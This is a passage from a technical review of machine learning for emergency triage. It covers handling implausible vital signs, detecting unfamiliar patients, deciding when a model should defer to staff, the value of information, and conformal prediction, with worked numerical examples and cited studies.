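At 41 °C, the predicted risk is 18% if w is 0.9 and 21% if w is 0.7. With few patients above 40 °C, training could easily produce either weight. At 98.6, the two networks make opposite predictions with high confidence, giving a risk of 0.07% if w is 0.9 and 99% if w is 0.7. Networks with units whose output levels off would settle at some fixed risk, which might also be wrong.

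Impossible numbers can damage a model during training too. Subedar and colleagues found a heart rate of 9,999,999 in an older version of MIMIC's intensive care data. Their limits removed only 507 of 1,158,296 heart rates (0.04%), but the standard deviation fell from 9,291.5 to 24.4. Developers often divide an input by its standard deviation before training a linear model or a neural network. A difference of 100 beats a minute would then be 4.1 units with the cleaning but only 0.01 units without it, which would have little effect on the model. Decision trees avoid this problem because they use only the order of the values.

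### Deleting or clipping extreme values

A strict filter can remove very sick patients along with wrong numbers. Liu and colleagues used records of 189,167 emergency patients in Boston to predict admission to intensive care, and removed patients with any value outside their limits. This excluded everyone with a recorded respiratory rate below 10, including everyone whose breathing was slow enough to score 3 points in NEWS2. Slow breathing can be a sign of an opioid overdose or exhaustion, but a model trained on the remaining patients has no examples to learn this from. The test patients came from the same filtered data, so the best AUROC, 0.81, measures how well the model ranks patients without extreme readings.

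Liu and colleagues acknowledge that extreme values could carry important clinical information and that the limits they set may have excluded meaningful data. They suggest that future studies try clipping, which moves an extreme value to the nearest limit, or a machine-learning method for finding anomalies.

They also used a statistical rule that flags any value outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). They reviewed the flagged values and kept those that were clinically plausible. Without this review, the rule would treat ordinary signs of illness as errors when the middle half is very narrow. Among the 95% of patients who did not need intensive care, the middle half had respiratory rates of 16 to 18 breaths a minute. Applied to that group, the rule would flag any rate above 21, including the rate of 22 for the coughing woman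 in the first example.

Deletion can also hide an extreme value without removing the patient. *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning* (Gomes, Dhanoa and colleagues, 2025) describes the AiSEPTRON study of children under 16 at a London hospital. Its triage model used 35,795 records to predict which children would receive antibiotics. The researchers removed out-of-range vital signs, which they attributed to human error, and kept the rest of each child's data. In the training and validation data, they filled the gaps by regression on the other variables, as they did for readings that nobody had taken.

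This repair is sensible if every removed value was a mistake, but if some were real, the training data would pair a very sick child's outcome with an estimate based on the other readings, and that estimate would usually be closer to normal. The main text doesn't give the limits or explain whether they varied with age, although the children ranged from newborns to teenagers. Temperature was the model's second most important input, after the triage category, so mistakes in cleaning the temperature data could affect the predictions.

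The test could not reveal such a problem because Gomes and colleagues used a test set of 2,557 children with complete original data. The AUROC of 0.80 therefore does not cover children whose readings the filter had removed, and a live system would still need a way to handle them. For the 4,700 children who had blood tests, clinical staff also searched scanned notes for missing vital signs, which takes more work than imputation but can recover the real reading.

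Clipping replaces a value outside set limits with the nearest limit, so an extreme value stays very low or very high. With a lower limit of 30, a real pulse of 18 becomes 30 and still scores 3 points in NEWS2. But if a nurse types a pulse of 80 as 800, an upper limit of 200 changes it to 200, and a patient with a normal pulse appears to have a dangerously fast one.

Arora and colleagues' tool, Trust-MAPS, uses a more elaborate form of clipping. It changes a patient's values by the smallest total amount that satisfies all its rules, including those for blood pressure and change over time. It then measures how far each corrected value is from the healthy range and gives that distance to the prediction model, so the mistyped pulse would count as evidence of severe illness.

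In a test on 40,336 intensive care patients, the correction step raised the AUROC for predicting sepsis from 0.785 to 0.882. Some of that gain may have come from better estimates of missing values, because the step also adjusts values the software had filled in. Adding the correction to another team's stronger model raised the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.903. Trust-MAPS also needs six hours of readings, which a triage nurse doesn't have.

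### Strict or permissive limits?

Strict limits catch more errors, but they also reject real values, mostly from very sick patients. Suppose that among 100,000 arrivals, 60 people have a real pulse below 40 and another 30 are recorded below 40 because of typing errors. A lower limit of 40 removes the 30 errors, along with 60 real readings that are among the most urgent. Reducing the limit to 1 keeps all 60 real readings but also nearly all the errors.

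Subedar and colleagues chose permissive limits so that they would remove only values no patient could have. They kept heart rates up to 600 because the heart's electrical rate can reach about 500 during ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. That makes sense for a heart monitor in intensive care, but the right limit depends on the device as well as the patient. At triage, the pulse usually comes from a finger sensor or a nurse's count, and a patient in ventricular fibrillation has no pulse. A triage pulse of 459, the highest value left in the cleaned data, would therefore almost certainly be an error.

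Better accuracy is not a reliable sign that a filter is right. Removing impossible values slightly reduced accuracy in predicting long intensive care stays, but Subedar and colleagues still recommend it because a model should not rely on such values. They are more critical of filters that drop whole records with too many gaps, because this changes which patients remain. Their account of how these filters affect predictions of death is inconsistent. They describe a very negative effect from all of them, but also report that one improved the results, which they attribute to an artificially easier task.

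A graded score avoids a single cut-off. *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations* gives each value in American veterans' records a quality score and lets researchers choose their own threshold. It recommends repeating an analysis with different thresholds where necessary. In a validation study, the method found 89% of wrong heights and 75% of wrong weights. Of the values it flagged, 14% of the heights and 28% of the weights were false alarms. The method uses repeated measurements of the same person, which most triage records lack, so a similar score at triage might well do worse.

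For live triage, it seems best to reject values automatically only outside wide limits, and to ask the nurse to check values outside narrower ones. Researchers cleaning old records have to decide from the data alone whether a pulse of 18 was real, but a nurse can count the patient's pulse again. Each check would take a few seconds and avoid discarding a real reading, although staff would learn to click past the warnings if there were too many.

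### Keeping rejected values in the record

Many studies treat rejected values as missing. The COVID-19 study replaced out-of-range vital signs with nulls. Subedar and colleagues did the same, then filled any hour without a valid reading with zero. A rejected heart rate of 9,999,999 could therefore reach the model as 0, the same value it would receive for an hour when nobody took a reading.

A rejected value and a missing one usually have different causes. A rejected value means somebody tried to take the measurement, which may suggest that they saw a reason to measure that patient. The failure may also be a clue to the patient's condition, since an oximeter can give an implausible reading when a patient is cold and in shock. A missingness indicator does not record why a value is blank, but a separate input for "measured but rejected" would let the model learn the difference, provided the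 training data contain enough such cases and label them consistently.

The original number can also show how to correct the mistake. Arora and colleagues accept temperatures from 25 to 45 °C, which is 77 to 113 °F. The two ranges don't overlap, so an entry of 98.6 in a Celsius field almost certainly means 98.6 °F, and the software can suggest 37.0 °C for the nurse to confirm. A systolic pressure of 18 is harder to correct because the true value could be 108, 118 or 180, so the software should ask for a new reading rather than guess.

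Stored rejections are also useful to the hospital. Arora and colleagues suggest that a correction tool could alert staff when one measurement has recurring errors. If one blood pressure machine accounts for most of the rejected readings in a week, someone can replace the cuff. Staff can only trace errors this way if the record keeps the original entry, the reason for rejecting it, the device and time, and any value the model used instead.

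## Can a model recognise a patient unlike those it was trained on?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each record a novelty score, which should be high for unfamiliar patients, including those with an unusual combination of ordinary readings, such as the earlier example of a temperature of 38.0 °C with a pulse of 52. If the score crosses a threshold, the system can warn the nurse or withhold its prediction, as the sepsis model COMPOSER does.

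Researchers usually test a detector on a mix of patients like those in training and patients from some other group. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the other group gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If it is below 0.5, the detector tends to give unfamiliar patients lower novelty scores than familiar ones, which is worse than having no detector.

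### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest detector flags a patient as unfamiliar when the triage model's confidence is low. A model that predicts a 2% risk of critical illness is 98% confident that the patient will not become critically ill, and it is least confident when it predicts a 50% risk. But confidence depends on how far the patient is from the boundary between the two answers, which can have little to do with how many similar patients were in the training data.

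Another approach is to train several models on the same task and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the novelty score. The score is low if five models give a patient risks of 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 13%, and high if they give 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 85%. A version that needs less computation runs one neural network several times, switching off a different random set of its units each time. Both versions rely on the predictions agreeing for patients who resemble many in the training data and differing for other patients.

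Distance detectors measure how far a record is from the training records. Developers first standardise each input, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose a patient's temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and his pulse is 1.5 below. His squared distance from the average patient is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. A patient with the same fever and a pulse 1.5 above average also gets 4.5, although that combination is common. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For two inputs z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, it is

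D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.5, the patient with the fast pulse scores 3 and the one with the slow pulse scores 9. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures a patient's distance from the most similar training records. Either method can use the vital signs themselves or the numbers a neural network calculates from them.

Density detectors estimate how common each kind of record is in the training data and flag the rare kinds. A related method, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. It learns to do this for familiar patients, so a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar one. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler version. If PCA compresses the two readings in the example into one number, it rebuilds the patient with a fever and a fast pulse exactly, but it rebuilds the patient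 with the slow pulse as an average patient, with a squared error of 4.5.

### Why corrupted records can look familiar

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested detectors of unfamiliar data alongside models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used 21,139 stays from an older version of MIMIC and 38,072 from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. To imitate corrupted data, they picked one of 588 inputs at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, repeating this with 100 different inputs.

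As the numbers became more implausible, most measures of confidence and disagreement got worse at detecting them, although detection should have become easier. The AUROCs of these measures fell well below 0.5.

Two models can make more confident predictions, and agree more closely, for an impossible temperature than for a real fever. The Fahrenheit temperature entered as Celsius in the previous section shows how. Suppose two logistic models both predict a 2% risk at 37.0 °C, but one adds 0.25 to the log-odds for each extra degree and the other adds 0.35. For a patient at 39.5 °C, they predict 3.7% and 4.7%. If someone enters 98.6 as a Celsius temperature, both predict more than 99.99%, and the gap between them shrinks from one percentage point to about a thousandth of a percentage point.

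Ulmer and colleagues give a similar explanation for neural networks. A network divides the possible patient records into regions that extend outward without limit, so its predictions can remain confident even for patients very different from those it was trained on. Averaging several networks widens the band of uncertainty between regions, but predictions for most records far from the training data remain confident.

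Four methods avoided this pattern. Two of them, the autoencoder and a form of PCA, use only the record, not the prediction. The third is an ensemble that ties each network to a different random starting point, which probably keeps the networks from becoming too alike. The fourth, a network that learns a range for each weight, predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 in MIMIC and 0.61 in eICU, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for the others. The researchers suspect that it detected corruption because it had not fitted the data well.

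They also held back real groups of patients from training, chosen by ethnicity, sex, diagnosis or type of admission, and tested whether the detectors could identify them. In the Boston data, the detectors identified only the newborns. Even the autoencoder and PCA performed poorly on the other groups.

### Other hospitals and other ages

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, ran a larger comparison with 24 detectors and newer versions of the same two databases. In the far-OOD test, the detectors learned from one database and had to recognise patients from the other. In one near-OOD test, they learned from patients over 70 and had to recognise younger ones. These are some of the AUROCs for detectors that learned from eICU:

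| Detector | Patients from MIMIC | Patients aged 70 or under | One input × 10 | One input × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a simple neural network | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.405 | 0.142 |
| Mahalanobis distance inside a deeper network | 0.969 | 0.516 | 0.744 | 0.913 |
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.900 |
| Normalising flow, a type of density model | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.702 | 0.877 |
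| Local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a record's neighbourhood is | 0.965 | 0.495 | 0.844 | 0.905 |

The best methods recognised patients from the other database almost perfectly, but no method had an AUROC above 0.52 for age. When the detectors were trained on MIMIC instead, the best AUROC for age was 0.57. Confidence again failed to detect corrupted data, although with a transformer, another type of network, it did not fall below chance in eICU.

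The near-perfect results may partly reflect differences in record-keeping. The inputs included the number of times staff took each measurement, so a detector could have used these counts, rather than differences between the patients, to tell the databases apart. A triage record usually has one reading of each vital sign, so the counts would not help there.

According to *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark removes the feature used to split the patients. In the age test, the detectors therefore had to infer from other measurements whether someone was over 70, and in intensive care those measurements overlap heavily between age groups. A triage system that records age could apply a simple rule instead. The age result is more worrying for characteristics that nobody records, such as an early pregnancy or a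 drug that slows the heart.

Canevaro and colleagues' own detector compares two copies of a network, one trained and one untrained. Familiar patients activate the parts that training has changed, and unfamiliar ones activate parts that still match the untrained copy. On eICU, its AUROC was 0.505 for age and 0.614 for ethnicity. For inputs multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000, it was 0.646, 0.830 and 0.898. The team reports better overall results than competing detectors, but on eICU it compared the detector only with methods that work from a trained network. In the 2023 benchmark, the local outlier factor, a much older method, had scored higher on the same kind of corruption, at 0.844, 0.894 and 0.905, so two years of work had brought little progress on these tests.

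A detector may also reject ordinary patients because they come from an unfamiliar place. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied general-purpose models that make predictions from a table of labelled examples. They wanted a detector to accept a known class of record from a new source, such as a new user, and reject an unknown class. On six tasks, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 0.05 to 0.16 when the known classes came from new sources. In one gesture-recognition dataset, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.51 for known classes from new sources, and 0.76 for an unknown class. If triage models behave the same way, a detector could be more likely to reject a patient with pneumonia at a new hospital than a patient with a new disease at a familiar one.

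One remedy is to hold some sources out of the reference data, measure how novel their ordinary records look, and judge new records against that baseline. This method performed best in a comparison of 17 detectors on 14 datasets. A developer with records from several hospitals could do something similar by leaving out one hospital at a time.

All the clinical detector tests so far used intensive care data, where patients have many measurements over hours or days. A detector in an emergency department would have much less data for each patient. Emergency departments also change over time, and *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) notes that little research has examined how such changes affect predictions made at triage.

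### How a filled gap hides an unfamiliar patient

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models for triage, treats differences between hospitals and missing information as separate challenges. But they interact in a detector of unfamiliar patients, because the value filled in for missing data is also used to calculate the novelty score.

Take a detector that uses six standardised readings and measures the squared distance from the average patient:

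D² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² + z₅² + z₆²

Standardising gives each reading an average of 0 and a variance of 1 among the training patients, so each squared term averages 1 and the expected distance for a complete record is 6. A reading filled with the training average has a z of 0 and adds nothing to the distance. If three of the six readings are filled this way, and the gaps are unrelated to the values, the expected distance falls to 3, so the incomplete record looks more typical because fewer of its readings were measured.

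Records with filled values are less likely to be flagged. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a threshold of 12.6 flags 5% of complete records from familiar patients but only about 0.6% of those with three filled values. A patient whose six readings are all two standard deviations from average has a distance of 24, far above the threshold. If three of those readings are missing and have to be filled, the distance drops to 12 and the detector does not flag the patient.

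Developers can partly fix this by leaving out the filled-in values and setting the threshold for the number of recorded ones. For three readings, the 5% threshold is 7.8, so the patient with a distance of 12 would be flagged. But no threshold can reveal what the missing readings would have shown, so a patient whose three recorded values are normal will still look typical even if the other three would have been extreme.

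Because vital signs are correlated, filling in a missing one with the average can make a patient look more unusual. Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8, and a patient's systolic pressure is two standard deviations above average. If the diastolic pressure is 1.6 standard deviations above average, as the correlation predicts, the squared Mahalanobis distance for the pair is 4. If the diastolic pressure is missing and the software fills in the average, the squared distance rises to 11.1. This is well above the 5% threshold of 6 for two readings, so the detector would flag the patient because of the value the software filled in.

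Other fill values cause larger false alarms. If the average pulse is 85 and the standard deviation is 17, a missing pulse entered as 0 is five standard deviations below average and adds 25 to the squared distance. A detector would then flag almost every record with a missing pulse, whatever the patient was like.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about how missing values affect the detection of unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values in the inputs they used, so their AUROCs apply only to patients with every input recorded. Ulmer and colleagues filled missing values with averages but did not report whether detection was worse for those records. This gap in the evidence matters at triage because the most urgent patients often have incomplete records.

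### A triage model trained on adults and tested on children

Yang and Mitr (2026), in *Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Triage with Modality Dropout*, tested an emergency triage model on patients it was not meant for. Using visits from MIMIC and an American national survey of emergency departments, they trained the model only on adults and then tested it on 5,581 children.

The model uses a logistic regression to combine two estimates of the triage level. XGBoost makes one from vital signs, age, sex and pain score, and the language model Bio_ClinicalBERT makes the other from the chief complaint. The researchers measured agreement with the recorded triage level by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one.

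| Inputs | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and other structured data | 0.424 | 0.302 |
| Chief complaint | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| Both | 0.633 | 0.331 |
| Both, with modality dropout | 0.636 | 0.351 |

Modality dropout hides one of two sources of information at random during training, so that the model cannot depend too heavily on either. It improved performance more in children than in adults, but the gap between the two groups barely narrowed. The gain in children was 0.020, which is small enough that chance may explain part of it.

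Some drop in accuracy was to be expected, because normal vital signs change with age and the model's trees were trained on no children. Accuracy improved with age and was highest, at 59.4%, among patients aged 13 to 17, who are most like adults.

Vital signs can't fully explain the drop, because performance fell even more when the model used the chief complaint alone. Children may come to hospital with different problems from adults, or the same complaint may imply a different urgency in a child. The source of the data could matter too. At least 93% of the adult records came from MIMIC, so if most of the children's records came from the national survey, the model was also being tested on different hospitals and a different way of recording complaints.

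Yang and Mitr did not test a detector, and a general one might have missed some of the children. If the adults in the training data have an average age of 50 with a standard deviation of 20, a two-year-old is 2.4 standard deviations below the average. That adds only 5.8 to the squared distance, which is not enough to trigger a flag unless other readings are also unusual. A rule restricting the model to adults, like the age limit for NEWS2, would catch every child whose age is recorded.

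### Rare patients and wrong predictions

A detector finds patients who look different from the training data, but clinicians mainly want to know when a prediction is likely to be wrong. A model can still predict well for patients who look unfamiliar. Ulmer and colleagues found that patients from the eICU and MIMIC databases barely overlapped when plotted together, yet a model trained on either database predicted deaths well in the other. Withholding all those predictions would have discarded useful ones.

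The reverse case, where a detector misses patients for whom the model predicts poorly, is more dangerous. When the researchers left emergency admissions out of training, the detectors could hardly distinguish them from the remaining patients. The models' AUROC for predicting death in this group was only 0.71 to 0.74, well below their results for patients in general. A hospital would get worse predictions with no warning, and might not notice until it had treated many such patients.

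Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, tested whether predictions get worse as patients look less familiar. They studied 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals, using XGBoost to predict death or a return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. An autoencoder scored each patient's novelty. Among patients at an Amsterdam university hospital, the hospital's own model ranked patients less well as novelty rose. Models from the other two hospitals were less accurate overall but fairly stable across most of the range. All the models did worse for patients above the 99th percentile of novelty, so for the other hospitals' models the score was a useful warning mainly at the top of the scale.

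A model can badly misjudge risk even for a type of patient that was common in its training data. Cardiac surgery patients made up about 60% of the test patients at one of the other hospitals, and that hospital's model predicted an average risk of 4.7% for them, close to the true rate of 4.3%. For cardiac surgery patients at the university hospital, the same model predicted an average risk of 8.5%, when the true rate was 2.2%. The error arose because outcomes after the same kind of operation differed between the two hospitals. A detector that checks only inputs cannot reliably find such errors. Dam and colleagues conclude that imported models need careful recalibration before use.

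Rare patients are still worth flagging, because when a model's data include very few similar patients, nobody has been able to check how accurate its predictions are for them. Those predictions may be right, so a novelty score is better understood as a warning about missing evidence than as an estimate of the chance of error.

### Choosing test patients for a detector

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, propose that developers test a detector on the unfamiliar patients it is likely to meet. They recommend three kinds of test group:

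- Patients whom fixed criteria exclude, for example by age. A developer of an adult triage model could use children.
- Patients who are excluded only for now. A triage model built for untreated arrivals could face people whose vital signs have already responded to oxygen and fluids.
- Patients with a new or under-represented disease, whom the developer can imitate by withholding a known disease from training.

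One study tested novelty detectors at an Amsterdam intensive care unit, using a model meant for patients about to be discharged. The detectors were trained on each patient's last day in the unit and then scored earlier days. All but one gave higher novelty scores the further a patient was from discharge. A normalising flow distinguished earlier days from the last day almost perfectly once patients were four to five days from discharge.

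The test on a new disease used 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 with suspected COVID-19. The flow's AUROC was above 0.90 for both groups, while three other methods exceeded 0.70 for confirmed cases. Because the flow performed so well even when infection was only suspected, it may have been detecting severe lung disease in general, or a change in how the hospital collected data.

A detector's results at one hospital are a poor guide to its results at another. The flow was among the best methods in Amsterdam, but not in one of Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests on MIMIC. In that test, the detectors were trained on heart surgery patients and had to recognise patients first admitted to other units as unfamiliar. The flow's AUROC was 0.318, compared with 0.797 for the best method.

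Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn that a detector may wrongly flag familiar patients as unfamiliar because their outcome is rare, such as the 4.9% in their data who died or returned to intensive care. Level 1 patients pose the same problem at triage. In the triage dataset where they made up 1.9% of visits, a detector that flagged the most unusual 2% might flag many of them, even though recognising them is the model's most important task. Zadorozhny and colleagues advise developers to check novelty scores separately for patients with the rare outcome. A separate detector for each outcome would not work, because the software would have to predict the patient's outcome before choosing one.

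They also suggest showing which inputs caused a flag and asking clinicians to review the most unusual patients. Knowing the cause could help a triage nurse decide what to do next. If a temperature of 29.1 °C caused the flag, the nurse should measure it again and perhaps warm the patient urgently, but if an age of two caused it, the model is the wrong tool for that patient.

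## When should a system withhold its score?

A system should withhold its score and pass the case to staff when a wrong score is likely to do more harm than asking a person to decide. This is called deferral. It takes staff time, and staff may also choose the wrong triage level. But an inaccurate score can lead to worse decisions than no score. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), a study of 259 clinicians, participants decided correctly 66% of the time without AI, 56% when shown inaccurate predictions, and 64% when the system withheld those predictions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

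### Working out the cost of each answer

Take a model with only two levels, high and low acuity. Suppose under-triage costs 3, over-triage costs 1 and deferral costs 0.3. If p is the probability that the patient is high acuity, the expected costs are:

- answering "low": 3p
- answering "high": 1 − p
- deferring: 0.3

If p is the patient's risk, the expected loss is 3p for answering "low", 1 − p for answering "high", and 0.3 for deferring. "Low" therefore has the smallest expected loss when the risk is below 10%, and "high" does when it is above 70%. Between 10% and 70%, the model should defer. If it had to answer every time, it would switch from "low" to "high" at 25%, where 3p equals 1 − p.

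| Risk of high acuity | Cost of "low" | Cost of "high" | Cost of deferring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Low |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Defer |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Defer |
| 80% | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | High |

The 25% threshold follows a general rule. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) defines such a threshold as the probability at which the decision-maker is indifferent between acting and not acting. If C is the loss from acting unnecessarily and B is the benefit of acting when needed, the threshold is C / (C + B), here 1 / (1 + 3).

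A model that can defer should do so when the risk falls within a band around the threshold, and this band narrows as staff time becomes scarcer. If the penalty for deferring is 0.6 because the department is full, the model should defer only when the risk is between 20% and 40%. If the penalty is above 0.75, the model should never defer, because the expected penalty for answering peaks at 0.75, when the risk is 25%.

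Some systems defer whenever the model's confidence in its most likely answer falls below a fixed level. This can't reproduce the cost rule, under which the system defers for a patient with a 20% risk but answers "high" for one with an 80% risk. The model is 80% confident in its most likely answer for both patients, so a system using a fixed level would defer for both or neither.

A fixed deferral penalty is also a simplification, since waiting for a second opinion does more harm to a sicker patient. If the penalty were 0.2 + 0.4p, the deferral band would run from about 8% to 57%, and the model would output "high" at a lower value of p.

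The calculation depends on p, the estimated risk, being right. If software fills a gap with a normal value and estimates the risk at 8%, the rule classifies the patient as low risk, even if the patient's true readings would have given 40%. So the system should calculate how far the missing values could move the estimate before it applies the rule.

### Could the missing values change the decision?

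For a points score, the system can start by calculating the range of possible totals. The feverish man with no recorded respiratory rate or oxygen saturation has a partial NEWS2 total of 3, and his full total could be anything from 3 to 9. That range crosses both the urgent threshold of 5 and the emergency threshold of 7, so his partial score cannot show which response he needs.

Other incomplete records are enough to determine the response. A patient with 7 NEWS2 points and no recorded temperature needs an emergency response whatever the temperature is. But an incomplete record can almost never rule out the need for an urgent review, because any missing vital sign could score 3 points, and a single 3 prompts one. The only item that cannot score 3 is whether the patient is breathing air or oxygen, which adds at most 2. If only that item is missing and the others total 2 or less, the patient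 stays below the urgent threshold either way.

A partial NEWS2 total can therefore be enough to justify an alert, but it is hardly ever enough to rule out the need for one. Without any statistics, software could show an alert as soon as the recorded points justify it and withhold a low total until the record is complete.

For a statistical model, the range comes from substituting plausible values for the missing one. In the earlier illustrative model, each extra breath per minute adds 0.1 to the log-odds. If a missing respiratory rate could be anything from 8 to 40, the odds at 40 are about 25 times the odds at 8. A patient with a 3% risk at 8 breaths would have a 43% risk at 40, so the recorded values alone would not be enough to decide between "low", "high" and deferral.

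Ranges are cautious because they give an unlikely value as much weight as a likely one. With several gaps, nearly every range will cross a threshold, and the system will defer nearly everyone who has an incomplete record. The same-decision probability takes account of how likely each value is. It is the probability that the system would make the same decision if it knew the missing values:

SDP = Σ P(m | o) × [D(o, m) = D(o)]

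Here o stands for the recorded values and m for one possible set of missing values. D is the decision, and the square bracket equals 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes. In *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, Chen, Choi and Darwiche propose using the same-decision probability to decide when to stop gathering information and what to gather next.

Suppose the two missing readings would score as follows among patients with the man's pulse, blood pressure and temperature. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the two readings as unrelated.

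| Points | Respiratory rate | Oxygen saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% |

Multiplying the percentages for each pair of readings gives an 18% chance of a total of 3 or 4, a 45% chance of 5 or 6, and a 37% chance of 7 or more. If the software fills both gaps with normal values and decides that no urgent response is needed, the same-decision probability is 18%, so there is an 82% chance that complete readings would call for a stronger response. The highest same-decision probability for any decision is 45%, for the response to a total of 5 or 6.

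The result depends on where the thresholds are. If the department raised its urgent threshold from 5 to 6, the 18% would become 36% with no change in the patient. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) sets out properties that help in studying this dependence.

A high same-decision probability shows only that the missing values are unlikely to change the decision, which could still be wrong if the model is poor. The measure also counts every change of decision equally, so a figure of 95% could leave a 5% chance that the patient is close to death. A triage system therefore also needs to consider how much harm a wrong decision could do.

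### Choosing the next measurement

The value of information is how much a measurement would reduce the expected loss from a decision, before subtracting any loss from taking the measurement. For the man with the fever, the right response is the one his full NEWS2 total would trigger. Suppose the loss is 3 for each level the response is too low and 1 for each level it is too high.

| Response | Chance that it is right | Expected cost |
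|---|---|---|
| No urgent response | 18% | 3.57 |
| Urgent | 45% | 1.29 |
| Emergency | 37% | 0.81 |

If staff had to act at once, they should choose the emergency response, even though the urgent response is more likely to be right. Whether they should measure something first depends on how much they would gain by doing so.

If his respiratory rate scores 0 or 2 points, the best response will have an expected loss of 0.6, and if it scores 3, the expected loss will be 0.3. Weighted by the percentages above, the average is 0.51. Counting his breaths therefore lowers the expected loss from 0.81 to 0.51, a reduction of 0.30. The same calculation gives a reduction of 0.30 for measuring his saturation. The nurse should start with whichever takes less time, probably the saturation, because using a finger clip is quicker than watching his chest.

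Measuring both is worth 0.81, more than the two separate values added together, because the full total leaves no doubt about the response. Suppose each measurement takes staff time worth 0.35. A program that looks only one step ahead would take neither measurement, since neither is worth more than 0.30 alone, but together they are worth 0.81 and take only 0.70 of staff time. Methods that look further ahead are called "nonmyopic", which explains the title of the 2013 paper.

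Looking ahead gets harder as the number of possible measurements grows. Chen and colleagues prove that calculating either the same-decision probability or the nonmyopic value of information belongs, in general, to a class of problems for which nobody expects a fast exact method. This doesn't matter for NEWS2, whose seven items allow only 4,096 combinations of points, but a model with hundreds of inputs would need approximations. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* simplifies the calculation by assuming that each test has two possible results and that the results are independent once the diagnosis is known. The second assumption is false for triage readings, because pneumonia can speed up breathing and lower saturation together. Treating these readings as independent would count part of the evidence twice.

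Calculating the value of information also shows which patients need another measurement and which need a clinician. Suppose two patients each have an estimated risk of 20%, and the two-level model would defer both, with a loss of 0.3 each. For the first, only the temperature is missing, and no reading would change the risk, so taking it is pointless. For the second, only the oxygen saturation is missing. It has a 75% chance of being normal, which would lower the risk to 5%, and a 25% chance of being low, which would raise it to 65%. After a normal reading the model can answer "low" with a loss of 0.15, and after a low one it should still defer. The reading would reduce the expected loss from 0.30 to about 0.19, so the nurse should take it if doing so adds a loss of less than 0.11.

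A related quantity, conditional mutual information, measures how much a new input reduces uncertainty about the outcome once the other inputs are known. Dong (2026) uses it in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* to assess what each source of data adds. It is less suitable for choosing a triage measurement because it doesn't measure whether the result would change the decision. A reading that would change a patient's risk from 2% to either 1% or 6% is informative, but the two-level model would output "low" in both cases.

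All these probabilities have to come from patients whose readings staff recorded. If a nurse could not get a saturation reading because the patient was cold and in shock, data from patients with readings will make a normal value look too likely. The same-decision probability will then be too high for a reassuring decision, and the value of trying again may look too small. A score range avoids this problem because it uses no probabilities, which is a reason to prefer it when staff tried to take a measurement and failed.

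### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that should include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. When there are two triage levels, the system can give an answer if the set contains only one level and defer if it contains both.

The method needs a group of patients with known outcomes whom the developers did not use for training. In the version used by You and colleagues, each of these calibration patients gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that is 0.85. For a new patient with a 20% risk, "low" scores 0.20 and "high" scores 0.80, so both are below the cut-off and stay in the set. For a patient with a 5% risk, "high" scores 0.95 and drops out, leaving only "low". If the cut-off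 were 0.35, the set would be empty for a patient with a 50% risk, because both answers would score 0.50.

The guarantee requires the calibration patients and the new patient to be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are inaccurate.

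This guarantee holds only on average over all patients, which makes it weak for triage. If 5% of patients are high acuity, the sets could miss every one of them and still include the right answer 95% of the time. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* found an imbalance in the opposite direction in intensive care. Its sets included the true outcome more than 90% of the time overall, but fell notably short of that for patients who survived. Developers can calibrate each outcome separately if they have enough past patients with the rarer one.

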